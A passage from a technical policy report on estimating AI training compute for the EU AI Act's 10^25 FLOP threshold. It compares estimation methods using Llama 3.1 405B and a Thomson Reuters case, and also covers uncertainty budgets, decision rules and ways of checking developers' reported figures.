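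Model utilisation is also a weak check on the architecture-based estimate because developers usually calculate it from the same formula. *Efficient Parallelization Layouts for Large-Scale Distributed Model Training* (2023) does this for Meta's first 65-billion-parameter LLaMA, which processed 380 tokens per second on each A100 chip. At 6 operations per parameter per token, that is 1.48 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or about 48 percent of the chip's peak (the paper's own figure is 49.5 percent). Multiplying this percentage by the peak, the number of chips and the running time cancels the peak and leaves 6 × parameters × tokens processed, so the two methods agree almost automatically. Their agreement shows that the records of time, chips and tokens are consistent, but it would not reveal a wrong parameter count.

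A developer that hasn't measured hardware utilization has to assume a figure. The Commission's worked examples use 50 percent. In one, an image generator is trained for 200,000 chip-hours on A100s, which comes to 200,000 × 3,600 × 3 × 10^14 × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 operations, just above the Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. Epoch AI's guide suggests 40 percent for models other than large language models, which puts the same training run at 8.6 × 10^22 operations, just below the threshold.

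### Llama 3.1 405B both ways

Meta disclosed unusually full details of Llama 3.1 405B in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) and the model card. All 405 billion parameters are active, and Meta trained the model on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The simple formula gives 6 × 4.05 × 10^11 × 1.56 × 10^13 = 3.8 × 10^25 operations.

The JRC study's more detailed count is 4.06 × 10^25 floating-point operations, about 7 percent higher than the simpler estimate because it includes attention. About 95 percent of the training used texts of around 8,000 tokens, where attention adds 4 percent, and about 5 percent used texts of around 131,000 tokens, where it adds 67 percent. The weighted average is 7 percent.

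The hardware-based estimate uses the roughly 30.8 million H100 chip-hours listed in Meta's model card. At peak speed, the chips would have performed 3.08 × 10^7 × 3,600 × 9.89 × 10^14 = 1.1 × 10^26 operations in that time. Meta reported a utilisation of 43 percent for a stage with short texts and 38 percent for the stage with the longest texts, so the estimate is between 4.2 × 10^25 and 4.7 × 10^25 operations.

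That is 10 to 24 percent above the simple formula and 3 to 16 percent above the detailed count. The remaining gap probably comes from the chip hours. To match the detailed count, utilisation would need to average 37 percent over all 30.8 million hours, just below both reported figures. Meta's utilisation figures describe particular set-ups while training was running, but the hours may also include restarts, pauses and later training stages.

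All these estimates put Llama 3.1 405B well above the EU threshold and below the US one. For a model trained with a quarter of the compute, the choice of estimate would determine whether it exceeded the EU threshold. The simple formula would give 9.5 × 10^24, the detailed count 1.02 × 10^25 and the highest hardware-based estimate 1.2 × 10^25.

### A comparison of 23 models

The JRC study compared the two methods for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information. Such disclosure is rare. According to *Please Report Your Compute*, none of the papers that won awards or honourable mentions at three major AI conferences in 2021 stated their compute unambiguously.

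The two estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.68. They were strongly correlated, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would mean that one estimate perfectly predicts the other). But R² is a poor measure of accuracy near a threshold, because estimates that are off by a factor of two can still rank models well when the models differ greatly in size.

The study's standard deviation implies that the higher estimate was more than twice the lower for at least one model. If every ratio of the higher estimate to the lower were between 1 and 2, with an average of 1.4, the standard deviation could be at most about 0.5, and the reported figure is larger. That result conflicts with the study's own statement, based on earlier work, that the methods differ by at most a factor of two. Epoch AI's guide found a maximum ratio of 1.7, but for only a few models.

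Researchers disagree about which method to prefer. Epoch AI recommends the architecture-based approach where possible because utilisation is hard to estimate, and *Please Report Your Compute* also considers it generally more accurate. The JRC study mainly recommends the hardware-based approach to regulators, which is simple, covers any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal a model's design or dataset size.

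The Commission's exclusions weaken the case for relying on chip time. Only the main model's training counts, but if a chip trains the main model and a reward model at the same time, its utilisation doesn't show how many operations went to each. Chip time also leaves out work done on other companies' hardware, such as generating synthetic data with a rented model. The architecture-based approach can estimate the compute in both cases if the developer knows the models' sizes and the number of tokens.

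### Thomson's 85 percent

*Thomson*, an August 2026 report from Thomson Reuters, gives an example of a developer applying the EU's hardware formula. The company trained Qwen3.5-397B further on B200 chips, which have a peak of 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s each, and calculated the compute for each stage separately. The figures below cover only this additional training, and those for reinforcement learning include the 32 chips that ran an AI judge.

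| Stage | Chips | Days | Utilisation | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued pre-training | 128 | 11.8 | 85% | 2.5 × 10^23 |
| Preference training, two stages | 64 | 0.7 | 66% | 5.4 × 10^21 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 1 | 240 | 2.7 | 35% | 4.3 × 10^22 |
| Reinforcement learning, stage 2 | 256 | 5.7 | 56% | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Total | | | | 4.6 × 10^23 |

The total is about 2.2 times the estimate at a uniform 30 percent utilisation. For a compute threshold, the higher estimate is the cautious choice, although Thomson Reuters calls the 30 percent assumption "conservative".

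The company measured utilisation while training a smaller model and applied the results to the large one, but did not explain what it counted as utilisation. A rate of 85 percent would be extraordinarily high if it counted only useful arithmetic. Epoch AI considered even 75 percent very unlikely on a single chip, where utilisation is usually easier to keep high.

The report gives the 6PD formula as a cross-check but doesn't state its result. The model uses 17 billion parameters per token, and the budget for continued pre-training was 200 billion tokens, so the formula gives 6 × 1.7 × 10^10 × 2 × 10^11 = 2.0 × 10^22 operations. That is about a twelfth of the reported figure and only 7 percent of the chips' peak. Recomputing all activations would raise the share of peak to 9 percent, and attention over texts of 8,192 tokens could not plausibly account for the rest. The 85 percent is therefore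 probably the share of time the chips were busy. The mistake does not matter for the 10^25 threshold here, since even at full peak speed the additional training would total only 7.1 × 10^23 operations.

### An uncertainty budget

Metrologists list a measurement's sources of error in an uncertainty budget. In the budget below, the 1 percent entries are rough judgements, and the others follow from the cases above.

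| Input | Plausible error | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | Under 1% for a large model | Either direction |
| Tokens processed | About 1% with good logs | Either direction |
| Factor of 6, without attention | 2–7% in ordinary pre-training; 40% at 131,072 tokens for a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B | Too low |
| Chips and running time | About 1% with good logs; 17% if only the time includes slow restarts | Either direction; too high with restarts |
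| Peak speed | None if correct; a factor of 2 with the wrong number format | Cancels if utilisation uses the same peak |
| Utilisation, measured as useful arithmetic | About 6% | Either direction |
| Utilisation, including recomputation | About 25% | Too high |
| Utilisation, assumed from the 20–60% range | A factor of 1.7 | Either direction |
| Utilisation, measured as busy time | Up to a factor of 12 | Too high |

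Independent errors that can go either way partly cancel. The usual way to combine them is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6, 1 and 1 percent combine to just over 6 percent. Errors that always go the same way multiply, so a developer that counts recomputation in its utilisation figure and ignores slow restarts overestimates training compute by a factor of 1.25 × 1.17, or almost 1.5.

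Thomson Reuters published a margin of error for each utilisation figure, such as 56.3 ± 19.3 percent for the second stage of reinforcement learning. If the stages' errors are independent, these margins combine to about 13 percent of the total compute estimate. Replacing the 85 percent utilisation figure for continued pre-training with the 7 percent implied by the model's size and data would halve the total.

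## From an uncertain estimate to a legal classification

### Notifying the Commission

A developer's compute estimate takes legal effect through Article 52 of the AI Act, under which a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold, or of learning that it will. The Commission's guidelines tell developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 operations, the developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, even though the model does not exist yet. If it is lower, the developer should keep monitoring its actual and expected compute.

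Suppose a developer plans a training run of 9 × 10^24 operations and does not notify. Halfway through, it decides to add a stage of reinforcement learning that will take another 2 × 10^24. The expected total is now 1.1 × 10^25, and the two-week notification period begins with that decision.

The notification should give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method, including any approximations. At that precision, an estimate of 1.04 × 10^25 rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which looks the same as the threshold.

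The JRC study compares six moments when a developer could notify, ranging from data-centre planning, up to a year ahead, to the end of the training run. It favours the moment when the developer commits chips to pre-training, because the estimate is fairly reliable by then and most of the computation is still to come. The study's table places this moment between a few days and two weeks before training, but its summary gives three to four weeks. The study also proposes a second report after training and a third once the model is final. Developers that update a model continuously may have no single moment when they commit chips.

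A provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but its duties continue while the Commission decides. The guidelines place the burden of proof on the provider and rule out the argument that safety measures have already dealt with the risk. But the Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, which should help providers whose models are just above it.

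If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative and impose a fine. The heavier duties then apply from the moment the model met the threshold, so a provider that honestly underestimated its compute could have been in breach for months without knowing. The guidelines do not specify whether an honest estimate within the permitted margin would protect the provider.

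### Records and measurement methods

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including models below the threshold, to maintain technical documentation and hand it over on request. Under Annex XI, this documentation must include the computational resources used for training, the training time and the energy consumption.

Openly licensed models are exempt from the documentation duty unless they have systemic risk, so an open-source developer that believes its model is just below the compute threshold has no statutory duty to keep the records that could prove it wrong. Under the guidelines, every provider should document the assumptions and uncertainties in its estimate, but the guidelines are not binding.

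Article 53(5) lets the Commission prescribe methods of measurement and calculation so that documentation is "comparable and verifiable". As of July 2026, the power is still in the text and there is no sign that the Commission has used it. Energy reporting, which the same power covers, was among the items to set aside in the internal list of priorities that LexisNexis summarised in February 2026. A prescribed method could settle what counts as utilisation and when to include attention in the calculation. This would make estimates less uncertain, but the Commission would still need a rule for the remaining uncertainty.

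### The 30 percent margin

Under the guidelines, providers may use any method whose result is, in their best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent of the figure they report. A reported 9 × 10^24 therefore covers true values from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25. If all values in that range are equally likely, the chance that the model is above the threshold is the part of the range above 10^25 divided by the whole range:

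(1.17 − 1.00) ÷ (1.17 − 0.63) = 0.31, or 31 percent

The guidelines don't state how confident the provider must be that the true value lies within the margin. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that the true value is above the threshold is about 23 percent if the provider is 95 percent confident, and about 36 percent if it is only 68 percent confident.

If a developer reports between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 operations, the 30 percent margin around that figure includes the threshold, so the report alone can't establish which side the model is on. For example, a developer that actually used 1.25 × 10^25 operations could report 9.7 × 10^24 and still be within the margin.

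The guidelines come close to a decision rule when they tell providers to notify if "the estimated value meets the threshold", which uses the estimate without accounting for its uncertainty. But the same paragraph says that notification may be required when a provider can foresee that its model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. It is unclear whether a 31 percent chance is reasonably likely.

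### Who bears the error

JCGM 106 (2012), a metrology guide, covers this kind of decision. Its simplest rule, simple acceptance, compares the estimate directly with the limit. Alternatively, a regulator can add a guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the figure at which it acts. Placing the band below the limit catches more of the models that are truly above the limit, but also some that are not. Placing it above the limit has the opposite effect.

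The table applies these rules to two reports, using the full 30 percent margin as the guard band. If all values within the margin are equally likely, a model reported at 9 × 10^24 has a 31 percent chance of being above the threshold, and one reported at 1.2 × 10^25 has a 78 percent chance.

| Rule | Counts as above if the report exceeds | Report of 9 × 10^24 | Report of 1.2 × 10^25 | Who bears the error |
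|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 10^25 | Below | Above | Developers and the public |
| Guard band below the threshold | 7.7 × 10^24 | Above | Above | Mainly developers, through unnecessary duties |
| Guard band above the threshold | 1.43 × 10^25 | Below | Below | Mainly the public, through missed models |

A regulator can also narrow the band by accepting some risk of error. If it tolerates a 5 percent chance that a model classed as below the threshold is really above it, the cut-off rises from 7.7 × 10^24 to about 7.9 × 10^24.

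The deduction that German police make from a driver's measured speed works like a guard band above the limit. That makes sense for a fine, because the police should be fairly sure a driver broke the law before punishing them. Exceeding the compute threshold is not an offence, so this reason for favouring the developer is weaker.

A guard band above the threshold also rewards poor measurement. A developer with a 30 percent margin avoids the duties up to a reported 1.43 × 10^25, but if it improves its records and reduces the margin to 6 percent, that limit falls to 1.06 × 10^25. A band below the threshold rewards better measurement. The developer that reported 9 × 10^24 would count as above the threshold with a 30 percent margin but below it with a 6 percent margin, which would put the cut-off at 9.4 × 10^24.

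Simple acceptance doesn't itself reward a wide margin, but it lets a developer choose a convenient method. For the model with a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, a developer could leave out attention and report a figure just below the threshold that is still well within 30 percent of the more detailed count.

The best rule probably depends on the duty. Notification costs developers little, so requiring it when an estimate falls within a guard band below the threshold would do little harm. Evaluating and mitigating risks costs far more, so that duty could wait until the estimate itself exceeds 10^25 FLOP. But the Act attaches both duties to the same threshold, so requiring earlier notification would probably take new legislation.

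### Averaging two estimates

The JRC study proposes a different way to settle close cases. Developers would estimate their compute with both the hardware-based and the architecture-based approach, then use the average to determine whether the model exceeds the threshold.

The study's main text uses the geometric mean, the square root of the two estimates multiplied together. Its annex uses the harmonic mean, which is twice their product divided by their sum. Take estimates of 8.5 × 10^24 and 1.19 × 10^25, which differ by the factor of 1.4 that the study found on average:

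- Geometric mean: √(0.85 × 1.19) × 10^25 = 1.006 × 10^25
- Harmonic mean: 2 × 0.85 × 1.19 ÷ (0.85 + 1.19) × 10^25 = 9.92 × 10^24

The model is above the threshold under the main text and below it under the annex. The two means differ by only 1.4 percent, and the study could easily remove the conflict by using only one of them.

More seriously, averaging treats the gap between the estimates as random error. According to the study, the geometric mean reduces the difference from a factor of 1.4 to about 1.18. But 1.18 is only the factor between the mean and each estimate, and it doesn't show that the mean is closer to the truth. If one estimate is right and the other is wrong, the mean is less accurate than the right one. In the Thomson case, the reported figure for continued pre-training was about 12 times the architecture-based estimate, so if the lower figure is correct, the geometric mean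 would be about 3.5 times too high.

The study also uses the factor of 1.18, rounded up to 20 percent, to justify letting developers omit minor training techniques from their detailed accounts. Unlike random errors, omissions always make the total too low. If a developer leaves out 20 percent of its compute, the true total is 1.25 times the reported one, which leaves little of the Commission's 30 percent margin for other errors.

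Requiring both estimates is still useful because a large gap between them needs explaining. Finding the cause, such as recomputed activations or a wrong parameter count, would improve the result more than averaging the two estimates.

### How many models are near the threshold

Overestimating training compute by a factor of two can change a model's legal status. It would turn a training run of 7 × 10^24 operations into one of 1.4 × 10^25, which is above the EU threshold. The JRC study argues that errors of this size hardly matter because compute thresholds are a factor of ten apart. In its example, "even a 200% overestimate" (actually 100 percent) only turns a run of 2 × 10^25 operations into one of 4 × 10^25. Both figures are above the EU threshold and below the US one, so the example doesn't cover runs close enough to a threshold for the error to change their classification.

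How much this matters in practice depends on how many models are near the threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many models will exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, estimated the share that goes to training, and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

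| End of year | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

When the researchers applied their method to 2020–2023, the intervals contained every count they checked. The medians are probably too low, because the method relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many obscure ones. On the other hand, some of the models may never be sold in the EU. For three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, the JRC study's forecasts of how many models will exceed 10^25 range from 25 to 2,007, which is too wide to help a regulator plan.

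Kumar and Manning don't count models close to the threshold, but their figures allow a rough estimate. Subtracting the second column from the first gives 38 models between 10^25 and 10^26 at the end of 2025 and 53 a year later, an increase of 15. Their assumptions imply that models are spread roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. With a 30 percent margin of error, an estimate between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 can't show whether a model is above or below the threshold. That range covers about 27 percent of a tenfold step on the logarithmic scale, so about four new models a year would fall within it.

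In the same forecast, 32 models pass 10^25 during 2026, so the JRC study's argument holds for most of them. But four unclear cases a year are still a lot for a rule that carries large fines. These would probably come mostly from companies behind the leaders, since the largest training runs are far above 10^25.

If the threshold were raised to 10^26, as the JRC study recommends, about four models a year would still be too close to the threshold to classify, because the forecast also adds about 15 models a year between 10^26 and 10^27. Those four would be a larger share of the total, since only 17 models are forecast to pass 10^26 during 2026.

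### Checking a developer's figure

The Commission can check a reported figure by asking for the inputs to both methods and comparing the results. The JRC study suggests treating a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the provider has broken the rules. This test might expose a crude attempt to hide a large training run, but it would not help near the threshold, where a factor of 1.2 can matter. The study also suggests comparing the estimates with one based on energy use. All of these figures come from the provider, so a provider that falsified its records consistently could pass every comparison.

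Records from cloud companies are more independent than a developer's own. To bill customers, these companies already track how many chips each one rents, how the chips are connected and how long they run. Putting these figures and a typical utilisation rate into the hardware-based formula gives a rough ceiling on the customer's training compute. A developer could still split its training among several cloud companies, and the check is less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About 75 percent of data centres are outside Europe, according to the JRC study, so the Commission would need foreign cooperation or have to rely on developers to volunteer the records.

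The Commission also has new powers to inspect the models themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* describes a regulation, in force since 10 August 2026, that sets out how providers must give the Commission access to a model and how the Commission appoints independent experts. Such access can reveal a model's capabilities, but these are only indirect evidence of its training compute.

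Epoch AI, whose database supplies most public estimates, uses a model's capabilities to estimate its training compute when the developer discloses little else. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes the method. Researchers collect benchmark scores for models with known training compute, fit a curve relating compute to score on each benchmark, and use the curves to estimate how much compute would usually produce the model's scores. They then combine this estimate with anything known about the developer's chips.

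The JRC study suggests using a similar comparison to find developers that under-report compute, by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. Better training methods would produce the same pattern, so the comparison can help decide whom to investigate, but it is weak evidence of a false report.

Epoch AI attaches one of three confidence labels to each entry in its database, and each label stands for a 90 percent range. The last column shows how high an estimate must be for its whole range to lie above the EU threshold.

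| Label | 90 percent range | Clearly above 10^25 if the estimate exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Within a factor of 3 | 3 × 10^25 |
| Likely | Within a factor of 10 | 10^26 |
| Speculative | Within a factor of 31 | 3.1 × 10^26 |

The labels are coarse, and even a figure the developer published gets a range of a factor of three. Estimates based on second-hand reports, such as the one for OpenAI's GPT-4, are usually labeled speculative. These ranges are far wider than the Commission's 30 percent margin, so the public estimates can help identify developers to question but can't settle a close case. The wide ranges also make counts of models above 10^25 less certain, because whether a model is included often depends on such an estimate.

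### Measuring operations from power use

Inspectors might also be able to estimate training compute from the electricity that chips use, without seeing the developer's code or data. A researcher tested this in 2026 by running small programs that imitate the training of a language model. Software calculated the true number of operations in each program from the sizes of the tables of numbers being multiplied. The researcher used some of the programs to learn how much energy an operation takes, then estimated the number of operations in the others from their energy use.

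The first experiment measured the power use and memory activity of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for hobbyists and developers. The researcher split 21 programs at random into 14 for calibration and 7 for testing, and did this 200 times. The average error was 4.5 percent, but in 59 percent of the splits the estimate for at least one program was off by more than 10 percent.

The second experiment ran 88 programs on two linked V100 chips, an older data-centre model. The formula had a median error of 15.1 percent when it combined power use, memory activity and traffic between the chips, and 12.9 percent when it used power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals had a median error of 10.4 percent.

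The researcher then acted as a dishonest developer and wrote programs designed to produce low estimates. The most effective strategy raised the median error to about 25 percent, and the worst estimate was 41 percent too low. With an error of that size, a training run of up to 1.7 × 10^25 operations would appear below the EU threshold.

The ordinary errors are within the Commission's 30 percent margin, which is promising for a method that needs little more than a power meter. But the experiments used two old chips running short programs, not a cluster of tens of thousands, and the same person designed both the method and the attacks on it. Each experiment used a single number format, while real training often mixes formats that need different amounts of energy per operation. Power readings also can't show which operations legally count. A chip generating private synthetic data, which the Commission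 includes, may use as much power as one training a reward model, which it excludes.
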